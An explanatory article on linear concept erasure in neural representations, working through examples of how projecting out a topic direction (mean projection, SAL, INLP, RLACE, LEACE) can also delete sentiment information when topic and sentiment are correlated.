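# Projecting a topic out of a model's representations, and why sentiment can go with it

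## Topic and sentiment as directions in a representation

Concept erasure techniques alter the list of numbers that a neural network computes for an input, so that a simple classifier can no longer recover a chosen property from it, such as a person's gender or a document's language or topic. Most of these techniques look for the directions in which the property varies and delete them with a linear projection. The same directions can also carry information that someone wanted to keep.

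Suppose a retailer has thousands of film reviews that people have labeled positive or negative, and unlabeled reviews of kitchen goods. It trains a sentiment classifier on the film reviews to use on the kitchen reviews. Many of the words that separate good films from bad ones, such as "gripping" and "overacted", hardly occur in reviews of frying pans, and some words are positive for one kind of product and negative for another. *Unsupervised Cross-Domain Word Representation Learning* (Bollegala, Maehara and Kawarabayashi, 2015) gives the example of "lightweight", which is praise for a portable device and a complaint about a film. An engineer therefore proposes deleting "topic" from the representations so that only sentiment remains.

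In *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders*, Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira (2007) assembled a benchmark for this problem from Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances, with 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews in each category. In *Projecting Embeddings for Domain Adaptation*, Barnes, Klinger and Schulte im Walde (2018) trained a linear classifier on the words of the reviews in one category and applied it unchanged to another. It classified 82.4% of kitchen appliance reviews correctly after training on electronics and 73.2% after training on DVDs, where chance is 50%. These figures illustrate the gap between near and distant topics, but they are a poor guide to how accurate a current model would be, because the classifier didn't use a neural network.

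### Representations, probes and projections

A representation is the vector, or ordered list of numbers, that a model computes for an input. A vector that represents a whole text is also called an embedding, and there are several ways to get one. Barnes and colleagues averaged the 300-number vectors of a text's words. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, took vectors from a language model, using either the average over all the word pieces of a text or the vector at the last one.

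A direction is a vector whose orientation is all that matters. By convention its length is 1, which makes it a unit vector. The dot product v·h measures how far a representation h extends along a unit vector v, and is computed by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. A subspace is the set of all vectors that can be made by scaling and adding a given set of directions. One direction gives a line, and two give a plane. A linear probe is a classifier with a weight vector w and a constant b, both fitted to labelled examples. It predicts "positive" when w·h + b is above zero and "negative" otherwise.

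An invented example with two-number representations shows what the engineer hopes for. Topic varies along v = (0.8, 0.6), with films on the plus side and kitchen goods on the minus side, and sentiment varies along w = (−0.6, 0.8). The directions are at right angles because v·w = −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. Neither direction lines up with a single entry of the vector, and the same is generally true in real models. A negative film review with the representation h = (3, 1) has a topic value of v·h = 2.4 + 0.6 = 3 and a sentiment value of w·h = −1.8 + 0.8 = −1.

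Orthogonal projection deletes the component of h along v and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. As a matrix,

P = I − vvᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and vvᵀ is the table of all products of the entries of v. Here the rows of P are (0.36, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.64), so

Ph = (0.36·3 − 0.48·1, −0.48·3 + 0.64·1) = (0.6, −0.8).

The topic value of the new vector is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Its sentiment value is −0.36 − 0.64 = −1, as before. The same projection applied to four reviews gives this:

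| Review | h | Topic value | Sentiment value | Ph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film, positive | (1.8, 2.6) | 3 | 1 | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Film, negative | (3, 1) | 3 | −1 | (0.6, −0.8) |
| Kitchen, positive | (−2.2, −0.4) | −2 | 1 | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Kitchen, negative | (−1, −2) | −2 | −1 | (0.6, −0.8) |

A probe with weights (−0.2, 1.1) and constant −1.5 scores the two film reviews perfectly, at 1 and −1. The film data give no evidence against this probe, because all the films have the same topic value. But it gives the kitchen reviews −1.5 and −3.5, so it classifies both as negative. After the projection, the kitchen reviews coincide with the film reviews, so any probe that separates the projected film reviews also separates the projected kitchen reviews.

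A topic may need more than one direction. In that case, the rows of a matrix W are k unit vectors at right angles to each other, and the projection is P = I − WᵀW. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) explains that such a matrix is symmetric, that applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, and that it moves every vector to the closest point in the space without the deleted directions. The deleted directions form the kernel of P, and the remaining directions form its range. "Closest" refers only to distance between vectors. The formula contains no term for sentiment, and the sentiment values in the table were unchanged only because w was at right angles to v.

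### The origin of the method and the assumption behind it

Ravfogel and colleagues credit the idea to *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016). The paper studied word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word. In embeddings trained on Google News articles, the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" was close to the difference between "king" and "queen", and to that between "computer programmer" and "homemaker". Bolukbasi and colleagues computed the difference vectors for ten word pairs, such as she–he and daughter–son. They then analyzed these vectors with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. One direction accounted for most of the variance. They subtracted the component along it from the vector of every word on a list of gender-neutral words, then rescaled the result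 to length 1. The vectors for words such as "queen" kept a gender component.

In a check on the ten pairs, Bolukbasi and colleagues used crowd workers' lists of words gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and words gendered by stereotype, such as "sewing" and "football". Sorting the words by whether they lay closer to "she" or to "he" gave the right answer for 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotypical ones. The she–he contrast therefore captured what accompanies gender in news text as well as gender itself. They wanted to remove those associations from the neutral words, so the overlap was their reason to delete. Someone who deletes topic in order to measure sentiment needs the sentiment that accompanies the topic to survive. The topic projection also applies to every review, with no list of exempt items.

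The method assumes what Ravfogel and colleagues call the linear bias subspace hypothesis, which holds that some linear subspace fully contains the information about the concept. They note that the hypothesis extends from gender to any concept. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) expresses the broader linear representation hypothesis as h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, where the hidden state h is a sum of vectors, one for each concept it encodes. Under this hypothesis, a projection removes the topic vector from the sum, but it leaves the sentiment vector unchanged only if that vector has no component in the deleted directions.

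The assumption has fairly good support for sentiment. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues used template sentences about films to look for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small language models (*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, 2023). One of their methods subtracts the average vector of the negative examples from that of the positive ones. When they deleted the sentiment direction, classification of real film reviews lost 76% of its accuracy above chance, so the model's answers depended on that direction.

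Du and colleagues found that a single direction describes sentiment well on average but describes a given pair of texts rather poorly. They had the language model GPT-4o write positive and negative versions of 221 everyday events, each in eight styles: four tones, such as formal or casual, and four adaptations to a kind of reader, such as children or specialists. They then compared the paired representations in the models Llama, Mistral and Gemma. Averaged within tones and audiences, the differences between positive and negative lined up almost perfectly with one shared direction, with a median cosine of 0.953 to 0.975 (1 means the same orientation). For individual pairs, that direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference, and part of the remainder varied with tone and audience. Du and colleagues built matched pairs because ordinary positive and negative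 texts often also differ in topic and wording, as they do for the retailer's engineer.

It is not yet known how far linearity holds for other properties. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version, in which models represent every feature as a direction, from a weak one, in which they represent some features that way. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. For example, several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version has many supporting cases, including film-review sentiment and gender, but Lee and colleagues note that evidence for one feature in one model does not carry over to another feature or another model. Much of the literature assumes linearity in order to use linear tools. Researchers therefore need to check each time whether "kitchen goods" occupies a small linear subspace.

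### Why people erase concepts

Engineers remove directions from representations to improve transfer, the use of a classifier on data unlike its training data. *Robust AI-Generated Text Detection by Restricted Embeddings* (2024) removes subspaces so that a detector of machine-written text works on new kinds of writing. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) removes information about language from the embeddings of court summaries so that a search finds the same case in German and in French. Older methods for reviews had the same aim but worked differently. In the comparison by Barnes and colleagues, a neural network trained to predict the words that both categories share raised the accuracy of a classifier trained on DVD reviews and tested on kitchen appliance reviews from 73.2% to 80.3%.

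Barnes and colleagues nevertheless argued that such methods lose information because they have to weaken the features that depend on the topic, and that this loss does the most harm when the topics are very different. Their method keeps those features and maps them from one topic to the other. It beat the neural network in all eight transfers from Amazon reviews to tweets, but did worse on average in transfers between Amazon categories. Neither method is a projection, but the results suggest that removing topic information helps in some settings and reduces accuracy in others.

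Fairness was the original motive and remains a common one. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeats the deletion with a newly trained probe each time. It aims to keep classifiers from using protected attributes. Privacy is a related motive. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) consider hospitals that share embeddings of chest X-rays for diagnosing a collapsed lung. The embeddings also reveal whether the patient has a chest tube, a trace of past treatment that isn't needed for the diagnosis. To hide it, they test LEACE (*LEACE*, 2023), which blocks all linear probes for a concept while changing the vectors as little as possible on average. Chest tubes are strongly associated with the diagnosis, so here too the property to delete is correlated with the property to keep.

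Researchers also erase concepts to learn what a model relies on. A probe can show that a representation contains a property without showing that the model uses it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, therefore removed properties such as part of speech from the language model BERT and measured how its word predictions changed. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with the property's importance for the task. This use of erasure is the most vulnerable to entanglement, meaning any dependence between the concept and the main task. If deleting topic also deletes sentiment, researchers can't tell from a drop in performance which of the two the model needed.

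### When topic and sentiment occur together

The Amazon benchmark has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews in each category. A retailer's own archive need not. Suppose that it holds popular films and a bad batch of kitchen goods:

| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Kitchen goods | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 2,000 reviews, 1,800 are in the matching cells, so a classifier that ignores opinions and labels every film review positive and every kitchen review negative is right 90% of the time. If the kitchen goods improve the next year and half of their reviews are positive, the same rule is right on only half of those reviews. The correlation between topic and sentiment was spurious, meaning that it held in the original data but need not hold elsewhere. He et al. measure the strength of such a correlation as the difference between two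 shares. Here, that is the share of positive reviews among films minus the share among kitchen goods, or 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. In the Amazon benchmark, the difference is zero.

Linear probes do seem to rely on correlations of this kind. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) examines deception probes that do well on their own data but are sometimes unreliable on other data. A search using labels from the new data found 8 to 15 directions on which a probe trained only on the old data did nearly as well as one trained on the new data. The transferable signal was therefore present, but it was difficult to pick out the right directions without those labels.

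The correlation between topic and sentiment in the table makes erasing topic attractive but also risky. Film reviews are more positive on average than kitchen reviews, so the direction from the average kitchen review to the average film review can also point towards praise. If it does, projecting it out removes some information about sentiment too. Avitan (2026), in *MANCE*, writes that erasure is difficult in general because representations encode many concepts that correlate with the target. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) cites three earlier works that suggest linear erasure does remove information about the main task. It is also logically impossible to erase topic completely from this archive while keeping all the information about sentiment, because sentiment alone predicts a review's topic with 90% accuracy. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure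 and Steering* (2026) concludes more generally that perfect erasure and perfect preservation are incompatible when the content to be kept reveals the concept.

The engineer's proposal works without loss in the two-number example but looks doubtful in the archive. Anyone who wants to isolate sentiment this way needs to know when deleting the topic also deletes sentiment, and how much of it.

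## How a topic subspace is found and deleted

In the two-number example, the topic direction was given. For real reviews, the engineer has to estimate it from each review's representation x and topic label z. The methods below differ mainly in how they choose the directions to delete. In their basic form, none of them uses sentiment labels, so nothing in the computation favors deletions that preserve sentiment.

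### Directions from averages

Mean projection is the simplest method. The engineer averages the representations of the film reviews, does the same for the kitchen reviews, subtracts one average from the other and deletes the direction δ of the difference:

P = I − δδᵀ / (δᵀδ).

Dividing by δᵀδ, the squared length of δ, has the same effect as scaling δ to length 1 first. In the earlier example, the film reviews average (2.4, 1.8) and the kitchen reviews (−1.6, −1.2). The difference is (4, 3), which points the same way as v = (0.8, 0.6), so mean projection recovers the direction that the example assumed.

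*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compares mean projection with 35 rounds of INLP for removing gender from word embeddings. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as the 35 rounds. It also changed the rest of the space less, with randomly chosen words keeping more of their nearest neighbors and similarity scores staying closer to the originals. INLP did better on one test of stereotyped associations between words. Because averages are sensitive to outliers, the paper also proposes a version that uses a kind of median, which takes longer to compute.

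In *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022) introduced spectral attribute removal (SAL), which works for any number of topics. SAL turns each review's topic label into a list with a 1 in that topic's position and 0s elsewhere. It subtracts the averages from the representations and the labels, then computes their cross-covariance matrix Σ_xz, which has one row for each number in the representation and one column for each topic. An entry is positive if that number tends to be higher in reviews on that topic.

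A singular value decomposition of Σ_xz then gives unit directions at right angles to each other, ordered by how strongly they vary together with topic. SAL deletes the first few. Shao and colleagues keep deleting directions until the covariance of the next one is smaller than the largest by more than a chosen factor.

For two topics, SAL and mean projection are the same method. EleutherAI, a research group that develops erasure methods, gives the reason in a short derivation. If a share p of the reviews is about films, the film column of Σ_xz is

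Cov(x, z_film) = p · (film average − overall average) = p(1 − p) · (film average − average of all other reviews).

Each column is therefore a difference between averages, multiplied by a number that depends only on how common the topic is. If there are equally many film and kitchen reviews and their averages differ by (4, 3), the film column is 0.25 · (4, 3) = (1, 0.75). The kitchen column is the negative of that, (−1, −0.75). Both columns lie on the same line, and deleting that line is mean projection.

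One result in Shao and colleagues' paper seems to conflict with this. They took 15,000 word vectors from GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, half for male-associated words and half for female-associated ones. A linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly. Deleting one SAL direction made no difference, although one should be enough for two groups. Deleting two reduced accuracy to 50.2%. This pattern would appear if the average had not been subtracted from the vectors, because the first direction would then follow the average of all the word vectors and the second would follow the difference between the groups.

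### Directions from probes

INLP finds the directions to delete by training classifiers. The engineer trains a linear probe to predict topic and computes the probe's nullspace, which is the set of vectors its weights map to zero. Projecting every representation onto the nullspace makes that probe useless. The engineer then trains a new probe on the projected representations and repeats the process until no probe does better than always guessing the most common topic. *Null It Out* proves that each new probe is at right angles to the earlier ones, and that the rounds combine into a single orthogonal projection. With two topics, each round deletes one direction.

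The same paper describes a refinement that does use main-task labels. Linear probes that can't detect a topic in the whole archive may still detect it among the positive reviews alone. So in each round, the refined version trains the probe only on examples with one randomly chosen main-task label. For the retailer, some rounds would use only positive reviews and others only negative ones.

INLP needs repeated rounds because the direction of the best probe often differs from the direction between the averages. *LEACE* gives an example in its appendix, which applies here if we take its label as topic and its first number as sentiment. Let s be 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, and let t be 1 for films and −1 for kitchen goods. There is one review for each combination of s and t, so topic and sentiment are unrelated. Each review has the representation (s, s + t).

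A probe with weights (−1, 1) computes (s + t) − s = t, so it predicts topic perfectly. INLP deletes the direction (−1, 1), which replaces both numbers with their average, s + t/2. The film reviews now have values 1.5 and −0.5, and the kitchen reviews have 0.5 and −1.5. Topic is still partly predictable, since the rule "above 1 means film" is right for three of the four reviews. A second round deletes the only remaining direction, which also removes sentiment. Mean projection takes one step. The film reviews average (0, 1) and the kitchen reviews average (0, −1), so this method deletes the second number and keeps the first, which is s.

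Ravfogel and colleagues replaced the sequence of probes with one optimization problem, relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (RLACE). The engineer decides how many directions to delete. The method then looks for the projection that leaves even the best topic probe with the worst possible predictions. Written as a game between the probe's weights θ and the projection P, the problem is

min over θ, max over P, of Σₙ ℓ(zₙ, θᵀPxₙ),

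where the sum runs over the reviews and the loss ℓ is larger for worse predictions. Changes in θ lower the sum and changes in P raise it.

A projection either keeps a direction in full or deletes it, and the average of two projections is usually not a projection. An algorithm therefore can't move from one projection to another in small steps without leaving the permitted set. To allow small steps, Ravfogel and colleagues also permit matrices that partly shrink some directions, as long as the total shrinkage stays fixed. Their algorithm alternates between a small change in θ that reduces the loss and a small change in P that increases it. After each change in P, it moves P back to the nearest permitted matrix. In their experiments, the final matrix was close to a projection.

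On the GloVe vectors, deleting one RLACE direction reduced the accuracy of a linear gender classifier from 100% to almost 50%. Deleting 20 INLP directions did not reduce it that far, and deleting one to ten directions with the principal component method of Bolukbasi and colleagues had no significant effect. The result was similar for BERT vectors of short biographies. Deleting one RLACE direction lowered accuracy from 99.3% to 52.5%, slightly below the 53.5% from always guessing the more common gender. Deleting one INLP direction left it at 99.0%, and it took about 100 INLP directions to match one RLACE direction.

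*Null It Out* inferred from the long series of successful probes that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. The RLACE results suggest instead that a concept may be detectable along many directions even though deleting one well-chosen direction hides it from all linear probes.

For a probe fitted by least squares, Ravfogel and colleagues solved the game exactly. The direction to delete is the covariance between the representations and the label. With two topics, this is the direction of the difference between their average representations. INLP's first direction here is that covariance multiplied by the inverse of the representations' covariance matrix. In the four-review example, the game's solution is (0, 1) and INLP's first direction is (−1, 1).

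### When no linear probe can find the topic

The earlier methods had a common goal, linear guardedness, but no simple test of whether a projection had reached it. *Null It Out* defines the goal as no linear classifier being more accurate than always guessing the most common topic. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) requires that the best classifier of a given family gain less than a small amount ε of information over one that ignores the representation and always predicts the topics' proportions. *LEACE* defines representations as linearly guarded if no linear predictor b + Wx has a lower average loss than the best constant prediction, whatever convex loss is used. A loss is convex if the loss of an average prediction never exceeds the average of the predictions' losses. Squared error and the cross-entropy loss used in logistic regression are both convex.

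*LEACE* proves that this holds exactly when every topic has the same average representation. One half of the proof assumes equal averages and considers any linear predictor. Because the loss is convex, the predictor's average loss on the film reviews is at least the loss of its average prediction for them. Because the predictor is linear, that average prediction is its prediction for the average film review. The same holds for the kitchen reviews, whose average is the same vector. The predictor therefore does no better than a constant that gives every review the prediction for that vector.

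The other half starts from guardedness, the assumption that no choice of weights W improves on the best constant prediction under the cross-entropy loss. A small change in W from zero must then leave the loss unchanged to a first approximation. At W = 0, the rate at which the loss changes with the weights for topic j is −Cov(x, z_j), which is zero only if the average representation of topic j equals the overall average. All the topic averages must therefore be equal.

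In terms of the cross-covariance matrix, equal averages mean that every entry of Σ_xz is zero. If an engineer replaces x with Px + b, the new cross-covariance matrix is PΣ_xz, since adding a constant has no effect on covariance. The condition for linear guardedness is therefore

PΣ_xz = 0.

Guardedness holds if and only if the kernel of P (the directions that P deletes) contains every column of Σ_xz.

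The condition also determines how many directions an engineer has to delete. With k topics, Σ_xz has k columns, but they sum to zero because every review has exactly one topic, so at most k − 1 are independent. One direction is enough for films and kitchen goods, and three are enough for the four categories of the Amazon benchmark. In an experiment with 18 parts of speech in BERT, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions. INLP deleted 360 in 20 rounds, and a linear classifier could still predict part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

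Mean projection meets the condition, and so does SAL if it deletes all the directions with nonzero covariance. If RLACE deletes only one direction and reaches guardedness exactly, that direction must be the difference between the averages. INLP must also delete that difference to reach guardedness, whatever else it deletes. These statements hold exactly for the data the engineer used to compute the averages, but the averages will differ slightly on new reviews.

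### LEACE and oblique projection

Many matrices satisfy PΣ_xz = 0, including the zero matrix, which deletes everything. LEACE is the solution that changes the representations least, as measured by the average squared distance between the old vectors and the new ones. It uses the topic labels and the covariance matrix of the representations, Σ_xx. After subtracting the overall average x̄ from a representation, it proceeds in three steps:

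1. Whiten: multiply by W = Σ_xx^(−1/2). This removes the correlations between the numbers in the representation and gives every direction the same variance.
2. Project: find the component that lies along the columns of WΣ_xz, which carries the linear information about topic.
3. Unwhiten: multiply that component by W⁻¹ to return it to the original space, and subtract it from x.

With Q for the orthogonal projection onto the columns of WΣ_xz, the formula is

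r(x) = x − W⁻¹QW(x − x̄).

If the representations don't vary at all in some direction, a generalized inverse takes the place of the ordinary one.

For two topics the formula simplifies. Let c be the covariance between the representations and the topic label, and let a = Σ_xx⁻¹c. Then

r(x) = x − c · aᵀ(x − x̄) / (aᵀc).

The vector c points along the difference between the averages, and a contains the weights of a topic probe fitted by least squares. LEACE thus measures a review's topic with the probe and moves the review's representation along c by a matching amount. Mean projection uses c for both steps, while one round of INLP with a least-squares probe uses a for both.

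The projection is oblique because a and c usually have different orientations. An orthogonal projection moves each vector at right angles to the space in which it ends up. LEACE moves vectors along c into the space where the probe's score is constant, and it generally arrives at a slant. In the four-review example, c = (0, 1) and a = (−1, 1), which gives the following results:

| Review | x | One round of INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
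|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film, positive | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Kitchen, positive | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Film, negative | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Kitchen, negative | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Average squared change | | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

Mean projection and LEACE both make film reviews indistinguishable from kitchen reviews with the same sentiment, but LEACE changes the vectors half as much. Each vector's first number is s and its second was s + t, so LEACE can use the first number to restore the part of the second that has nothing to do with topic. A single round of INLP changes the vectors even less, but it doesn't hide the topic.

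Earlier work used orthogonal projections because they move each vector to the closest point of a fixed target space. But guardedness fixes only the kernel, so the engineer can choose the range, the space in which the projected vectors lie. Mean projection keeps the range at right angles to the kernel, whereas LEACE tilts it to reduce the average change to the vectors.

The tilt can cause a practical problem because an oblique projection, unlike an orthogonal one, can make vectors longer. In the LEACE paper, applying the method at every layer of a language model made the vectors at some layers grow until the computation failed. Using a weighted average of the LEACE and SAL matrices solved this. Both matrices satisfy PΣ_xz = 0, so any weighted average of them does too.

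### Why the smallest change does not protect sentiment

Whether LEACE also does the least damage to sentiment depends on what happens after the projection. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* proves that two projections with the same kernel lead to identical predictions if the engineer then trains a new linear classifier on the projected vectors without regularization (a penalty on large weights). The theorem applies to classifiers that depend on a representation only through a weighted sum of its numbers, such as linear and logistic regression, and it assumes that exactly one set of weights minimizes the loss.

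The proof uses the fact that the two projections, A and B, keep the same information. If A sends two reviews to the same vector, the difference between their representations lies in A's kernel. B has the same kernel, so it also sends the two reviews to a single vector, and the same argument works from B to A. So an invertible linear map F turns the A version of every review into its B version. For any weights θ on the A versions, the weights F⁻ᵀθ (the transposed inverse of F applied to θ) give the same scores on the B versions, so both classifiers can reach the same lowest loss. Since only one set of weights reaches it in each case, the fitted classifiers agree on every review.

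In the example, mean projection turns a review into (s, 0) and LEACE turns it into (s, s). A least-squares classifier for sentiment has the weights (1, 0) in the first case and (½, ½) in the second. It computes s in both cases, so LEACE's smaller change has no effect on the predictions.

Mean projection, SAL with all its directions, and LEACE have the same kernel, so the theorem covers all three. The kernel alone determines what a refitted linear classifier can still learn about sentiment, and the topic averages alone determine the kernel. If the difference between the film average and the kitchen average contains sentiment, all three methods delete the same sentiment information. INLP deletes that difference and usually further directions, so it leaves a refitted linear classifier with the same information as the other three methods do, or less.

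The assumption of a unique minimum can fail. If some weighted sum separates positive from negative reviews perfectly, logistic regression without regularization has no best weights, because larger weights always reduce the loss further. Perfect separation is common when a representation has more numbers than there are reviews. Engineers then usually add regularization, and refitting with regularization is one of two cases in which the range does affect the predictions.

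The reason is that the penalty depends on the weights, so the classifier no longer minimizes a function of the scores alone. To compute s, the classifier needs weights whose squares add up to 1 after mean projection but only to ½ after LEACE. The same penalty therefore shrinks the scores more after mean projection. The experiments in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* are consistent with this account. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters erased gender from BERT representations of biographies and refitted a classifier that recognizes professors. As they weakened the regularization, the differences between projections with the same kernel vanished.

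The range also matters when the main-task classifier is frozen, as it normally is for large language models, because retraining the last layer usually takes too much computation or data. Suppose the retailer's sentiment classifier has the weights (½, ½), so its score for each review in the example is s + t/2. Before erasure, the positive reviews score 1 on average. After LEACE they still score 1, but after mean projection they score only ½. All four reviews stay on the correct side of zero here, but in a less tidy case, halving the scores can push reviews across the threshold.

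Holstege and colleagues measured both situations on biographies from 28 professions. With the last layer frozen, erasing gender with SAL reduced the accuracy of predicting profession from 81.3% to 78.4%, while LEACE reduced it only to 81.1%. After refitting, the accuracy was 81.5% with SAL, 81.6% with LEACE and 81.6% without erasure. They used regularization in the refit, so the theorem did not guarantee that these accuracies would match. They suggest that gender and profession were too weakly related in the full set of biographies for the choice of range to matter. They also tested SPLICE, a projection with the same kernel whose range retains the covariance with the main task, and it did about as well as LEACE in both situations.

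An engineer who plans to refit the sentiment classifier can therefore choose among mean projection, SAL and LEACE largely for convenience. If the classifier is frozen, LEACE is the safest of the three, although its formula doesn't account for which directions the classifier uses.

### What guardedness leaves open

Two sets of vectors can differ even if their averages are equal. Suppose the film reviews lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the kitchen reviews at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both sets average (0, 0), so topic is linearly guarded. But the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every film review and −1 for every kitchen review, and a small neural network can learn that rule.

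Tests on GloVe vectors found a lot of such information. After 35 rounds of INLP, a linear classifier identified a word's gender association with 49.3% accuracy, but a neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. After RLACE, two kinds of nonlinear classifier exceeded 90%. Ravfogel and colleagues advise passing the projected vectors only to linear classifiers, such as the last layer of a network. Even then, *LEACE* notes that the probabilities from a logistic regression with several classes can reveal the erased concept to another classifier that takes them as input, because converting scores into probabilities is a nonlinear step.

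The equal-means theorem covers convex losses, and accuracy is not one of them, so a linear classifier can still beat chance when the class means are equal. Suppose three film reviews have the values 1, 1 and −2 along some direction, and three kitchen reviews have −1, −1 and 2. Both averages are zero, yet the rule "above zero means film" classifies four of the six correctly. Logistic regression won't find this rule, because its best weights are zero, but a search for the most accurate threshold will.

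An edit that uses each review's topic label can make the topic easier to find. EleutherAI derived a version of LEACE for cases where the labels are known during erasure. With two equally common topics, it shifts every film review by half the difference between the two topics' averages, and every kitchen review by the same amount in the opposite direction. This achieves linear guardedness with a smaller change than ordinary LEACE. But the shift depends on the label, so the new vectors can contain information about the label that the old ones did not. In preliminary experiments, deep networks trained on such vectors often predicted the concept better than networks trained on the originals. Ordinary LEACE applies the same formula to every review without using its label, so it can't add information about the topic.

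## Three ways in which deleting topic can delete sentiment

A simple model makes it possible to calculate how much sentiment mean projection, SAL and LEACE delete along with the difference between the topic averages. Let each review have the representation

x = s·a + t·b + noise.

As before, s is 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, and t is 1 for films and −1 for kitchen goods. The vectors a and b have length 1. Half of the reviews are positive, and half are about films. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.5 in every direction. Changing a review from negative to positive without changing its topic moves x by 2a, so a is the sentiment direction. Likewise, b is the topic direction.

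If a and b are at right angles, the score a·x equals s plus noise. A classifier that predicts "positive" when this score is above zero makes a mistake only if the noise exceeds two standard deviations in the wrong direction, so it is right 97.7% of the time.

Researchers use "entanglement" for several conditions that can lower this figure. Topic and sentiment labels may be correlated in the data, the directions a and b may overlap, or the same wording may express praise on one topic and criticism on another. The model above does not apply in the last case.

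### Correlated labels

Suppose first that a and b are at right angles but the labels are correlated. Let ρ be the average of the product st. It is 0 if topic and sentiment are unrelated, and 1 if every film review is positive and every kitchen review negative. In the retailer's archive, where 90% of the reviews fit this pattern, ρ is 0.8.

Among film reviews, s averages ρ, so the average film review is b + ρa. The average kitchen review is the negative of that, and the difference between them is 2(b + ρa). The deleted direction therefore contains sentiment, even though sentiment and topic are at right angles in the representation. In the plane of a and b, the projection keeps only the direction a − ρb. Along this direction, scaled to length 1, a review has the value

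(s − ρt) / √(1 + ρ²) + noise.

The projection has hidden topic as intended, since s − ρt averages zero for films and for kitchen goods. But it has done so by subtracting topic from sentiment. At ρ = 0.8, a positive kitchen review has the value 1.8/1.28 = 1.41 before noise, whereas a positive film review has only 0.2/1.28 = 0.16, which noise of 0.5 easily hides. The best possible classifier on the projected vectors has these accuracies:

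| ρ | Share of matching labels | Accuracy, matching | Accuracy, not matching | Original mix | Balanced mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 94.2% | 99.1% | 96.1% | 96.6% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 81.4% | 99.6% | 86.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 62.3% | 99.8% | 66.0% | 81.0% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 55.9% | 99.8% | 58.1% | 77.8% |

At ρ = 1, s and t are equal for every review, so s − ρt is always zero and no sentiment remains.

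Most of the damage at ρ = 0.8 comes from the mixing rather than the shrinkage. The sentiment vector keeps 78% of its length. If the classifier received each review's topic as a separate input, it could use different thresholds for films and kitchen goods and reach 94.1% in every group. Without the topic, it cannot distinguish a mildly positive value that belongs to a good film from one caused by noise.

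In this example, accepting a loss on the original mix for better results on new data is a poor trade. Without erasure, a least-squares classifier fitted to the archive relies on topic, but it is still right for 99.4% of the matching reviews and 89.9% of the others. On a balanced mix, its accuracy is 94.7%, compared with 81.0% after erasure. Erasure does better only if the correlation reverses so strongly that fewer than about 21% of the new reviews have matching labels.

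*Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) measures accuracy without erasure. As the correlation parameter rose from 0.5 to 0.9, a normally trained classifier's accuracy rose from about 84% to 89% in the two groups with matching labels and fell from about 83% to 70% in the other two. Ordinary training therefore disadvantages reviews that break the pattern. In the model above, erasure shifts this disadvantage to the reviews that follow the pattern, which are the majority.

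Refitting the classifier does not help, because only one direction is left in the plane of a and b. A frozen classifier has the same accuracies, and its scores show what has changed. The classifier a·x ignores topic completely. After mean projection at ρ = 0.8, its average score is (s − 0.8t)/1.64:

| Review | Share of archive | Average score before | Average score after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
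| Film, positive | 45% | 1 | 0.12 | 62.3% |
| Film, negative | 5% | −1 | −1.10 | 99.8% |
| Kitchen, positive | 5% | 1 | 1.10 | 99.8% |
| Kitchen, negative | 45% | −1 | −0.12 | 62.3% |

The classifier used to give equally positive reviews of films and frying pans the same average score. It now scores the film reviews almost a full point lower, so the attempt to remove topic has made its decisions depend on topic. With LEACE, the average score is closer to the original, at 0.79(s − 0.8t) instead of 0.61(s − 0.8t), but the noise grows in proportion, so the accuracies stay the same.

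Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, illustrate the same failure with profession as the main task and gender as the concept. Their classifier initially uses only the profession feature. They then train a gender probe and project out its direction, which also has a component along the profession feature. The projection reverses the profession feature of some people, depending on their gender, and makes the fair classifier unfair. They also prove that a gender probe can have such a component even when the gender feature alone predicts gender perfectly.

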